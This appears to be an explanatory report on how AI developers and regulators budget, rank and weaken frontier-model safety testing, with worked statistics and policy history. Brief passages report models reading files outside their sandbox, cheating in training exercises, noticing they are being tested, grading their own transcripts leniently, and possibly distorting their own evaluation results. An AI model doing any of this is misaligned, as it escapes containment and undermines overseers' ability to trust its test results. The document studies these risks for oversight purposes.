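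OpenAI took longer to prepare GPT-6 Astra, the bigger step, for release. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company still planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model. Three or four weeks later OpenAI confirmed the rating, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's Astra Just Crossed A Line. Now The Rules Get More Complicated* reports that it had delayed parts of the model's development to strengthen the safeguards. So the time before release has not shortened uniformly since GPT-4, and a company may take longer when its early results are alarming. But this protects the public only if the early tests are good enough to detect dangerous capabilities.

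### Getting more from each trial

Many evaluations waste trials on questions the testers have already settled. If a model solves a task in all of its first six attempts, another four add little information. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that tracks the uncertainty of each estimate during a test. When an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing, the tool moves on to the next one.

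*Knowing When to Stop*, by Pilditch, describes validation tests in which the tool removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials without changing the overall conclusions. The design was ten attempts at each of 200 tasks, the same as the invented company's. At $150 a run, the same reductions would save the company between $171,000 and $291,000 of the $300,000 that a round costs.

A team shouldn't count on saving that much, because the validation used public benchmarks and Pilditch notes that savings depend on the design of the evaluation. The tool also stops testing less readily when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a single rare success may be what the testers are looking for. It therefore can't make 30,000 clean trials as informative as 300,000, but it can free up money by shortening the easier measurements. A cautious team can start by applying it to a finished evaluation to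 see whether stopping early would have given the same answer.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. The full evaluation took five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. A team could use the short runs to learn that a new model is stronger and needs the full test. But it could not use them to reliably predict which new tasks the model would solve, which is usually what matters for a dangerous capability.

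For rare harmful answers, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a method of making rare events common and then correcting for it. They altered each model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version that gave harmful answers much more often. They then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it:

estimated harm rate = average of (h × probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version)

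Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, testers would most likely see no failures in 500 ordinary samples.

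These savings apply to one request at a time, so a company can't simply cut its 300,000 varied conversations to 30,000. The testers also need access to the model's inner workings, which external evaluators often lack. The experiments used models much smaller than frontier models.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A chatbot may receive billions of prompts, far more than anyone can test. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that behaviour never seen during development is therefore likely to appear in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict such behaviour from a small test in which it had not occurred.

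Their method begins with the probability p that a given prompt produces the harmful behaviour. Two prompts may both get a safe answer in a test, although one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful answer and the other 1 in a billion. The researchers turn each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a riskier prompt. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It suggests that, among the riskiest prompts, the share S that score above ψ often follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

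ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest prompt among n, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

(The paper prints a minus sign before b in this last formula, which appears to be a slip, since it doesn't follow from the line above.)

Suppose a company tests 1,000 prompts. The riskiest 1% each have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If p is the chance of a harmful answer, −ln p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter, for a tenfold increase in the number of prompts. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase, it will reach 3.9 at 100,000 prompts. The riskiest of those prompts would have about a 2% chance of producing a harmful answer, and someone who sent it 50 times would probably get one. Testing each of the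 original 1,000 prompts once would very likely have found no harmful answers.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. Their forecasts of the worst of 90,000 prompts, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve. This bias toward high forecasts is useful because forecasts that are too low create false confidence.

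The errors could be very large, though, and averaged 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even these errors made little practical difference, but the method doesn't provide error bars that a planner could use to spot a bad forecast.

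The cost of testing depends on whether testers can read a model's output probabilities. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single step with that access. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers drew 100 or more answers to each prompt and checked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts remained accurate, but drawing 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts takes 100,000 trials, which would cost $200,000 at $2 each. Angell and colleagues reduced this expense by combining importance sampling with the same kind of forecast.

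Jones and colleagues forecast at most about three orders of magnitude beyond their test, and they drew their test prompts from the same source as the prompts they forecast. Real users may behave differently, and attackers will adapt to whatever they find.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. A straight line fitted to common prompts can't account for a rare, riskier kind that never appeared in the test, and the true curve may also bend upward beyond the tested range.

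They changed the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, and trained the model so that forecasts from the first matched results from the second. They set up the training so that the model could not improve the forecast by becoming riskier. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold. On toxic prompts, the typical improvement for one small model was only about threefold. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so it is too early to budget for this method for testing frontier models.

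Testers can deal with part of the problem by deliberately including unusual prompts. If one kind of prompt makes up 1 in 10,000 of the prompts a model will receive, a random sample of 1,000 will miss it about 90% of the time. By the rule of three, testers would need about 30,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one. Writing 200 prompts of that kind would be far cheaper, provided that someone thinks to test for it. The testers would then have to report these results separately, or weight them by how rare such prompts are, because the test set would no longer resemble ordinary use.

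## Deciding what to test first and who should test it

A team that can't afford every required test has to rank them, and the most useful basis is what each result could change. A test is worth its cost if it might correct a wrong decision, such as releasing a model without a safeguard it needs, and if that decision would do serious harm:

value per dollar = (p × H) / c

Here p is the chance that the test corrects a wrong decision, H is the harm that decision would cause, and c is the cost of the test.

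The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice names four risks for signatories to assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Suppose the invented company adds manipulation to its own three dangers and cuts the cost of each test to $1 million or $2 million. Its $3 million budget still covers only two of the four tests.

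| Risk | Cost of test | Chance it corrects the decision | Harm of a wrong decision | Expected benefit | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | $1m | 20% | $1 billion | $200m | $200 |
| Loss of control | $2m | 10% | $3 billion | $300m | $150 |
| Biological weapons | $2m | 2% | $5 billion | $100m | $50 |
| Manipulation | $1m | 10% | $0.2 billion | $20m | $20 |

On these figures, the company should test for cyberattacks and loss of control. Biological weapons could do the most harm, but the company already assumes that its model can help make them and has installed safeguards, so another capability test would rarely change anything. Anthropic reasons similarly in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the account of the models' tests published at release. Anthropic says there that it may skip expensive studies of models that do not advance the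 frontier, because the results probably wouldn't change its risk assessment.

The inputs are guesses, so it helps to know which ones could change the choice. Biology would replace loss of control as the first test if its estimate were above 6% instead of 2%, since 6% of $5 billion is $300 million, the figure for loss of control. The estimate could easily be that high if nobody had checked whether the safeguards work, and in that case the company should test the safeguards instead of the model's knowledge of biology.

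The chance p is easier to estimate in parts:

p = chance of an unrecognised danger × chance the test finds it × chance managers act on it

For cyberattacks, the 20% might be 50% × 50% × 80%. The middle figure depends on sample size, elicitation and whether the model behaves normally during the test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A planner should therefore lower the middle figure for tests of behaviour.

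A low third figure is a poor reason to drop a test, because managers who ignored bad news could then cite their own record to cut the testing budget. It is better to have managers write down before the test which result would change the plan. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, for example, thezvi complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher score would have triggered its next biology threshold.

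Tests are especially valuable when the best estimate is close to a threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's rules is met when automation doubles the pace of AI progress. thezvi cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. A more precise measurement could have changed the decision. The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

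Ranking tests by benefit per dollar can also waste money when each test must be bought whole. With only $2 million, the company would buy the cyberattack test first, leaving too little for the loss-of-control test, and then add the manipulation test, for a total benefit of $220 million. The loss-of-control test alone would have been worth $300 million. With four tests, the company can compare every affordable combination in a few minutes.

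The two risks not chosen, biology and manipulation, still need a cheap check. The Code calls for signatories to run lighter tests throughout a model's life and to investigate further when the results are worrying. The invented company could take $50,000 from each of its chosen tests to pay for automated checks on the other two risks. If it had signed the Code, it would have promised to assess all four risks, so it could use the ranking only to decide how deeply to examine each one.

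### Rules that exempt models from testing

Regulators and companies also ration testing with general rules about which models need it. These rules are easy to apply because they use a number someone already has, but that number is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is.

The simplest way to choose which models to test is the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass it within a few years, which would spread the EU AI Office's staff over many models far from the frontier. They suggested raising the threshold, adding measures of capability, or giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption of risk. A compute threshold can also miss dangerous models, because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's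 answers, and because a model can do much more when its user pays for more tokens, which don't count as training compute.

California's Senate Bill 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. This spares small firms the paperwork, but revenue is a better measure of a company's ability to pay for tests than of the danger of its models. A laboratory with billions from investors but no product yet would fall below the revenue threshold.

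Other rules require a new assessment only after a set gain in capability. For example, Anthropic's 2024 safety policy called for one after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of other improvements. Such rules can miss cases where a model's behaviour gets worse while its abilities barely change. On Anthropic's own index of capabilities, Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 and Opus 5 scored 160.7, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour and more likely to cooperate with human misuse.

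The Code's exemption for models no riskier than an earlier "reference" model is more carefully drawn. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. There must also be no known difference in behaviour or safeguards that would make it materially more dangerous. The word "known" weakens the exemption, because a company that skips the behaviour tests is less likely to know of a difference.

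Small increases can also add up. If each model were 5% riskier than the last and the company compared it only with that one, the tenth successor would be 63% riskier than the original. The Code limits this drift by requiring the reference model to have completed a full assessment or to have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The second option allows reference models that nobody had assessed to the Code's standard, but they are much weaker than today's best models, so a new frontier model would be very unlikely to score low enough to qualify.

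If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten weeks after Fable 5.1, and at that pace it could release two more models before finishing the overdue tests.

### Using AI to run and review the tests

Automation could ease the shortage of staff, and companies already depend on it. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A model with harmful goals could use such access to distort its own results. Anthropic thought this unlikely because it had found no sign of such goals, but warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

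Using AI models greatly increases the amount of material that can be tested and reviewed. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, while its experts read hundreds. It also gave an older model, Mythos 5, access to many internal discussions and asked it to check a draft of the alignment section for omissions. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate, but noted that the draft described two other incidents only in aggregate and left out some known gaps in the tests. Few human reviewers could have read so much material before the release. Anthropic still wrote the instructions and decided how to respond to the criticisms.

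Errors that the tester shares with the tested model are harder to deal with. Suppose two reviewers each miss a fraction m of serious faults, and ρ, again between 0 and 1, measures how closely their misses coincide:

share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same 10 faults in 1,000. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both will miss the same 55. A second AI reviewer trained on the same data as the first may therefore catch far fewer additional faults than you would expect from its accuracy alone.

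There is some evidence of shared weaknesses at Anthropic. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Hiding the author's name should help, but a model might still recognise the style, so a grader from another company would be a useful second check.

Anthropic also found that about half of the exercises it used to train models to operate a computer either rewarded cheating or left room for it. Staff first noticed the problem through manual review. Earlier checks had relied on older models that couldn't find some of the shortcuts, and nobody had rechecked the exercises after the checking methods improved. Anthropic has since found that weaker models catch more of these faults when given much more compute. So some of the money saved on staff has to be spent on compute and repeat checks.

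Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* that Meta planned to automate a much broader set of reviews, covering up to 90% of its assessments of new features on Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a feature before launch. Under the new process, human review would no longer be the default. A product team would fill in a questionnaire, usually get an instant decision, and then confirm for itself that it had met any conditions.

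Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. But internal documents showed that it was also considering automating decisions about AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, objected that most product managers are not privacy experts and that the company judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Katie Harbath, another former employee, thought faster reviews needed more AI, with people checking it.

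Allyn and Bond described a plan, so their report can't show whether quality fell. Krieger's objection applies even if the AI reviewer is excellent, because the people answering its questions have a reason to make a project sound routine. Experts could detect this by auditing a random sample of projects from scratch, without seeing the questionnaire or the automated decision.

### What outside evaluators can do

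Outside evaluators are most useful where the company has a strong interest in the answer or has grown used to its own methods. Anthropic acknowledged that external evaluators had caught several recent incidents that its internal tests had not. An outside partner found that in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same.

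But outside testing often means a review of the company's evidence plus a few extra tests. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days, half the time the Code describes as appropriate for most risks. Its assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran three tests of its own and did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its thresholds. This was a sensible use of two weeks, but the assessment depends heavily on the accuracy of the company's information. thezvi had the same worry about METR's work on Mythos 5.2, which seemed to rest on very few tests.

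Access can also determine which model outsiders test. For security reasons, Anthropic required outside tests of prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads) to run with its blocking filters on. The filters redirected many requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 in one coding test. The result shows what customers would experience, but little about Fable 5.1 itself. Under the Code, companies should give evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate.

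Companies usually pay for this work. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, though some decline. Even when payment doesn't depend on the result, an evaluator who wants another contract may hesitate to challenge the company. OpenAI also has more direct control, because its contract terms require assessors to get its written approval before they publish, even if they want to warn the public of a serious danger before release. A planner should ask for the right to report such findings to a government body.

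OpenAI also pays specialists to try their own scenarios and score how much the model helps. This takes less preparation than a full evaluation, but small panels can disagree widely. When three chemists assessed Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it zero out of four. To widen the pool, OpenAI once gave access to unreleased models to outside safety researchers who applied by January 2025. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* describes the programme as an addition to formal testing, not a replacement for it.

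Qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer than the EU AI Office's own safety staff, according to Christoph. If ten companies each released three frontier models a year and wanted outside tests of every model for four risks, they would need 120 evaluations. A team that spent 20 business days on each could complete about 12 a year, so the companies would need ten full-time teams, even if releases were evenly spaced and no team needed time to develop new tests. Under the Code, a company can skip outside testing if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A company that expects to rely on outside evaluators should therefore book them before it knows the release date, and pay for the time even if the model is late.

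The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of leaving checks to the company under review. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some employees of aircraft makers to do certification work on its behalf, partly because it lacks the staff to do it all. It delegated much of this work on the 737 MAX to Boeing, including work on flight-control software that could push the nose down on the reading of a single faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020 the House Transportation Committee's investigators concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information, that the FAA had delegated too much, and that Boeing employees doing the FAA's work had conflicts of interest. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the FAA had detailed standards and could refuse to certify the aircraft, whereas no US agency certifies frontier models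 and AI companies mostly test under rules they wrote themselves. Regulators could also ground every 737 MAX, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Still, an overseer in either field needs enough experts of its own to notice which delegated checks it should repeat.

### When a postponed test becomes a neglected one

A low-ranked test may reasonably wait for one release. If the same test is postponed every time, someone should find out whether the risk is still unimportant or whether the test is just expensive and inconvenient.

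Dropping an uninformative test is good management when a better one takes its place, as happened with Anthropic's tests of whether its models could automate AI research. In February 2026 Opus 4.6 roughly reached the scores that Anthropic had set for ruling out the danger, so the company relied partly on a survey of 16 employees. In July thezvi objected in *Claude Opus 5* that the tests no longer distinguished between models and that there was no sign of a fix. In September Anthropic did not run them on Mythos 5.1, but it had meanwhile built a replacement, which tests whether a model can diagnose real problems that its engineers had solved. It also stated in advance that a model able to replace its researchers should score at least 85%.

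Safety arguments can also become outdated. Anthropic assesses each model's alignment risk mainly by updating the case it made for earlier models. thezvi considers this hard to avoid when releases are so frequent, but fears that the company will explain away a series of small changes and keep an argument that no longer holds. Anthropic's periodic risk reports partly address this by covering all its models together. In August 2026, the company used one to raise its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after the incidents that outsiders had caught.

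Other signs are easier to find in a company's own records. The postponed test may have no new date or no one responsible for it. The company may give the same reason for each delay, even though the model has changed. Staff may describe a cheap check as if it were the full test.

The team can guard against this in its ranking by raising its estimate of an unrecognised danger whenever it skips a test. Suppose the invented company starts with a 2% chance that the biology test will change its decision, and adds two percentage points for each untested release. After three such releases the chance is 8%, and biology moves ahead of loss of control in the ranking. If the estimate is still 2% after three untested releases, whoever approves the budget should ask why.

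## Lowering, delaying or attaching conditions to the requirement

Ranking helps a team choose which parts of a requirement to miss. Whoever wrote the requirement can also change it so that the team meets it in full, by asking for less, setting a later deadline, or making the duty depend on what others do.

The hypothetical company needs $9 million and 30 working days to test a new model for three dangers, but has only $3 million and 10 days. It could rewrite its rules to require only the testing it can do with that money and time. It could keep all three tests but allow itself to finish them six months after release. Or it could promise the full tests only if its main rivals run them too.

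Delaying the release would give the testers their 30 days before anyone used the model. Delaying the tests instead would let customers use the model before the tests were done, and the company would still have to find the missing $6 million. If the company releases a model every ten weeks and postpones the same tests each time, after a year it will owe about $30 million worth of testing.

The cost of a conditional duty depends on how likely the condition is:

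expected cost = q × R + (1 − q) × r

Suppose the full requirement costs $9 million, the reduced duty that otherwise applies costs $3 million, and the condition has a 10% chance of coming true. The expected cost is then $3.6 million. A promise to meet the full requirement only if an unlikely event occurs therefore costs little more than the reduced duty and gives the public little extra protection.

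### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since September 2023, so its changes are unusually easy to trace. The first version set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. It defined ASL-2, for the models of the time, and ASL-3, for the next level of danger. Anthropic also promised "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3, and so on", as quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The order matters because a company that writes a rule well in advance can't fit it to a model it is about to sell.

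In the first big revision of its policy, in October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that its testers would not have to rush. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some of the tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal.

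The same revision removed a rule to use 1% of compute for elicitation, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It instead required testers to match the effort they expected from people trying to misuse the model. The new rule may well require more, and a fixed 1% could be far too much for one test and too little for another. But an outsider with the company's records could have checked compliance with the 1% rule more easily.

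In March 2025, Anthropic dropped the promise to define the next level. It said that dangerous capabilities don't naturally come grouped in levels, so the promise added "unnecessary complexity". Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which covers theft of the model. Among the attackers the standard did not have to protect against, the only insiders had been highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The change extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and anyone inside the company whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft by an employee. The argument is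 reasonable, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, eight days after the change. The timing makes it hard to rule out that the company lowered the standard because it could not meet it before the launch.

The newsletter Obsolete reported on the day of the launch that Anthropic had reached ASL-3 without defining ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy included capability thresholds for ASL-4. However, Anthropic's 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests for whether a model was getting close to the next level, and the current policy had none.

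Obsolete also had to clarify that the main version history did not mention the broken promise, but a marked-up comparison linked from the same page did. Anthropic now explicitly lists the removal in its changelog and dates it to March 2025, five months after the revision the spokesperson had cited. In its summary of that update on the policy page, Anthropic still calls the update "minor" and describes the new commitment without mentioning the old one.

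### What Anthropic will do alone under version 3

Until 2026, Anthropic's central commitment did not depend on anyone else. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

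Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, keeps this division:

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
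| Help for well-funded teams to design new weapons of this kind | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses; advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security near level 4 of 5 on a scale by the research organisation RAND |
| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Publish the systems' abilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much likelier |
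| AI that automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Run ambitious security projects; log and analyse all critical development work; test alignment; find jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters do; publish reviewed reports | A strong argument that states, thieves, malicious insiders and the AI itself will not cause a catastrophe, probably with security near level 4 |

The middle column lists mostly activities, and the right-hand column mostly results. A planner can budget and staff activities in advance, but a company can complete all of them and still be unable to show that its model is safe. Anthropic expects, but doesn't guarantee, that it will meet the industry standard for basic weapons and sabotage. It makes no such forecast for new weapons or automated research.

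The policy still requires Anthropic to delay its work in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it must match or exceed their safeguards.

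The policy does not require a pause in a close race against a careless rival, the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even where the policy does not require it. If it goes ahead mainly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the policy's conditions at least make that excuse visible. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company accountable, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also publish how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

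In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change, including that governments had been slow to act and that tests had proved too ambiguous to persuade anyone else. Its models did well enough on quick biology tests that it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

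The remaining reason was that the higher levels might be impossible for one company to meet, although ASL-3 had been manageable. For example, Anthropic cited RAND's view that its top security level, SL5, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

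The example is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic itself recommends security near SL4, one level lower. The announcement contains no estimate of what SL4 would cost or how long it would take to build, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the requirement was impossible and how much was only expensive.

### Changes to the automated research threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside checks, such as giving the Trust the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers. Two of the revisions changed the definition of the automated research threshold, which Anthropic was approaching at the time.

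The April revision clarified that a doubling means twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers. In Anthropic's illustration, if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81. The July revision addressed the case in which AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors keep the overall pace of progress flat or slow it down. Anthropic decided that this would not count, explaining that it wants the threshold to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't indicate. The explanation makes sense, but the change makes the threshold harder to reach.

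After examining Anthropic's non-public data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, a week after the new definition took effect. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 by METR's calculation, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. At 1.97, the year in Anthropic's illustration would multiply effective scale by about 76.

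Anthropic decided in November that it had met the threshold. If it had rewritten the definition to avoid this, it gained only four months.

### The critics' case and Anthropic's reply

Semafor described version 3 as the end of Anthropic's pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. It quoted an executive who had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

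In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, included the rewrite in a list of Anthropic's recent failings, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin objected that the company had abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also criticised the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that Anthropic uses to meet legal requirements such as California's Senate Bill 53, for having no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. If Calvin is right, the legally enforceable document contains weaker promises than the voluntary policy.

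In thezvi's summary of his reply, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both documents as necessary for flexibility and listed safety decisions that had cost the company money. Anthropic's biology filters are strict enough to block legitimate scientists, and competitors use this to win customers. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against cyberattacks. Amodei thought the delay had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead.

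Amodei's examples show that Anthropic sometimes puts safety before revenue. They are less helpful as a defence of version 3, because Anthropic itself credits the old policy with pushing it to develop its biology filters. The company had to meet a detailed requirement before launch, and it found the resources. Past sacrifices also don't show what the company will do when a rival is closer or money is tighter, which is why people write such rules in advance.

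In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now wants a law to bind all frontier developers, with Anthropic taking voluntary first steps. These include a six-week delay to training its next model and a trial 14-day waiting period before new models help to improve later ones, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Like version 3, this proposal combines firm duties for all developers with flexible ones for a single company. Anthropic could not rewrite such a law as it can its own commitments, but until Congress passes one, the public has only those commitments.

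### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI added a condition to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to:

- confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
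- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, as did OpenAI's decision to make testing for disinformation optional.

The clause is sensible in principle, because if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm and still block legitimate users. But the conditions leave OpenAI a lot of room to weaken its safeguards. Suppose its safeguards stop 95% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival's stop 20%. If "more protective" means better than the rival, safeguards that stop 30% would meet that condition. The condition on overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it is met.

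The clause could also lead several companies to lower their safeguards. Suppose a third developer has the same clause and also stops 95% of attempts. It and OpenAI could each argue that lowering their own safeguards adds little risk, because attackers can already use the weakest model. If both did so and the careless rival then repaired its safeguards, two weakened models would still be on the market. None of the four conditions requires OpenAI to restore its old safeguards when the reason for lowering them disappears. A planner who writes a similar clause should add that requirement, with a date for checking it.

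OpenAI may change or remove this clause. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update when it referred to the framework.

The measures that accompanied the August announcement made OpenAI's safety requirements stricter. The company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. Constantin (2026) says in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring requires about 20% extra compute. So companies do sometimes raise a requirement after an incident, even when this delays training or takes substantially more compute.

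### The EU's delay to its high-risk rules

The EU's Digital Omnibus of 2026, a package of changes to its digital laws, postponed AI Act requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or banks use to assess borrowers. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight, among other things. The start date for these duties moved by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys, it moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

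The stated reason was that European standards bodies were late with the technical standards companies would use to comply, and many member states had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. A company could have spent heavily on compliance and then found that the standards required something else.

The Commission proposed starting the duties once the standards and other support were ready, and by the new dates at the latest. The Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. A start tied to readiness could have brought the rules in sooner, but companies would not have known when, and slow work on the standards would have prolonged the delay. A fixed date gives everyone a deadline, but if the standards are still missing in late 2027, the EU will have to choose between enforcing unclear rules and postponing them again.

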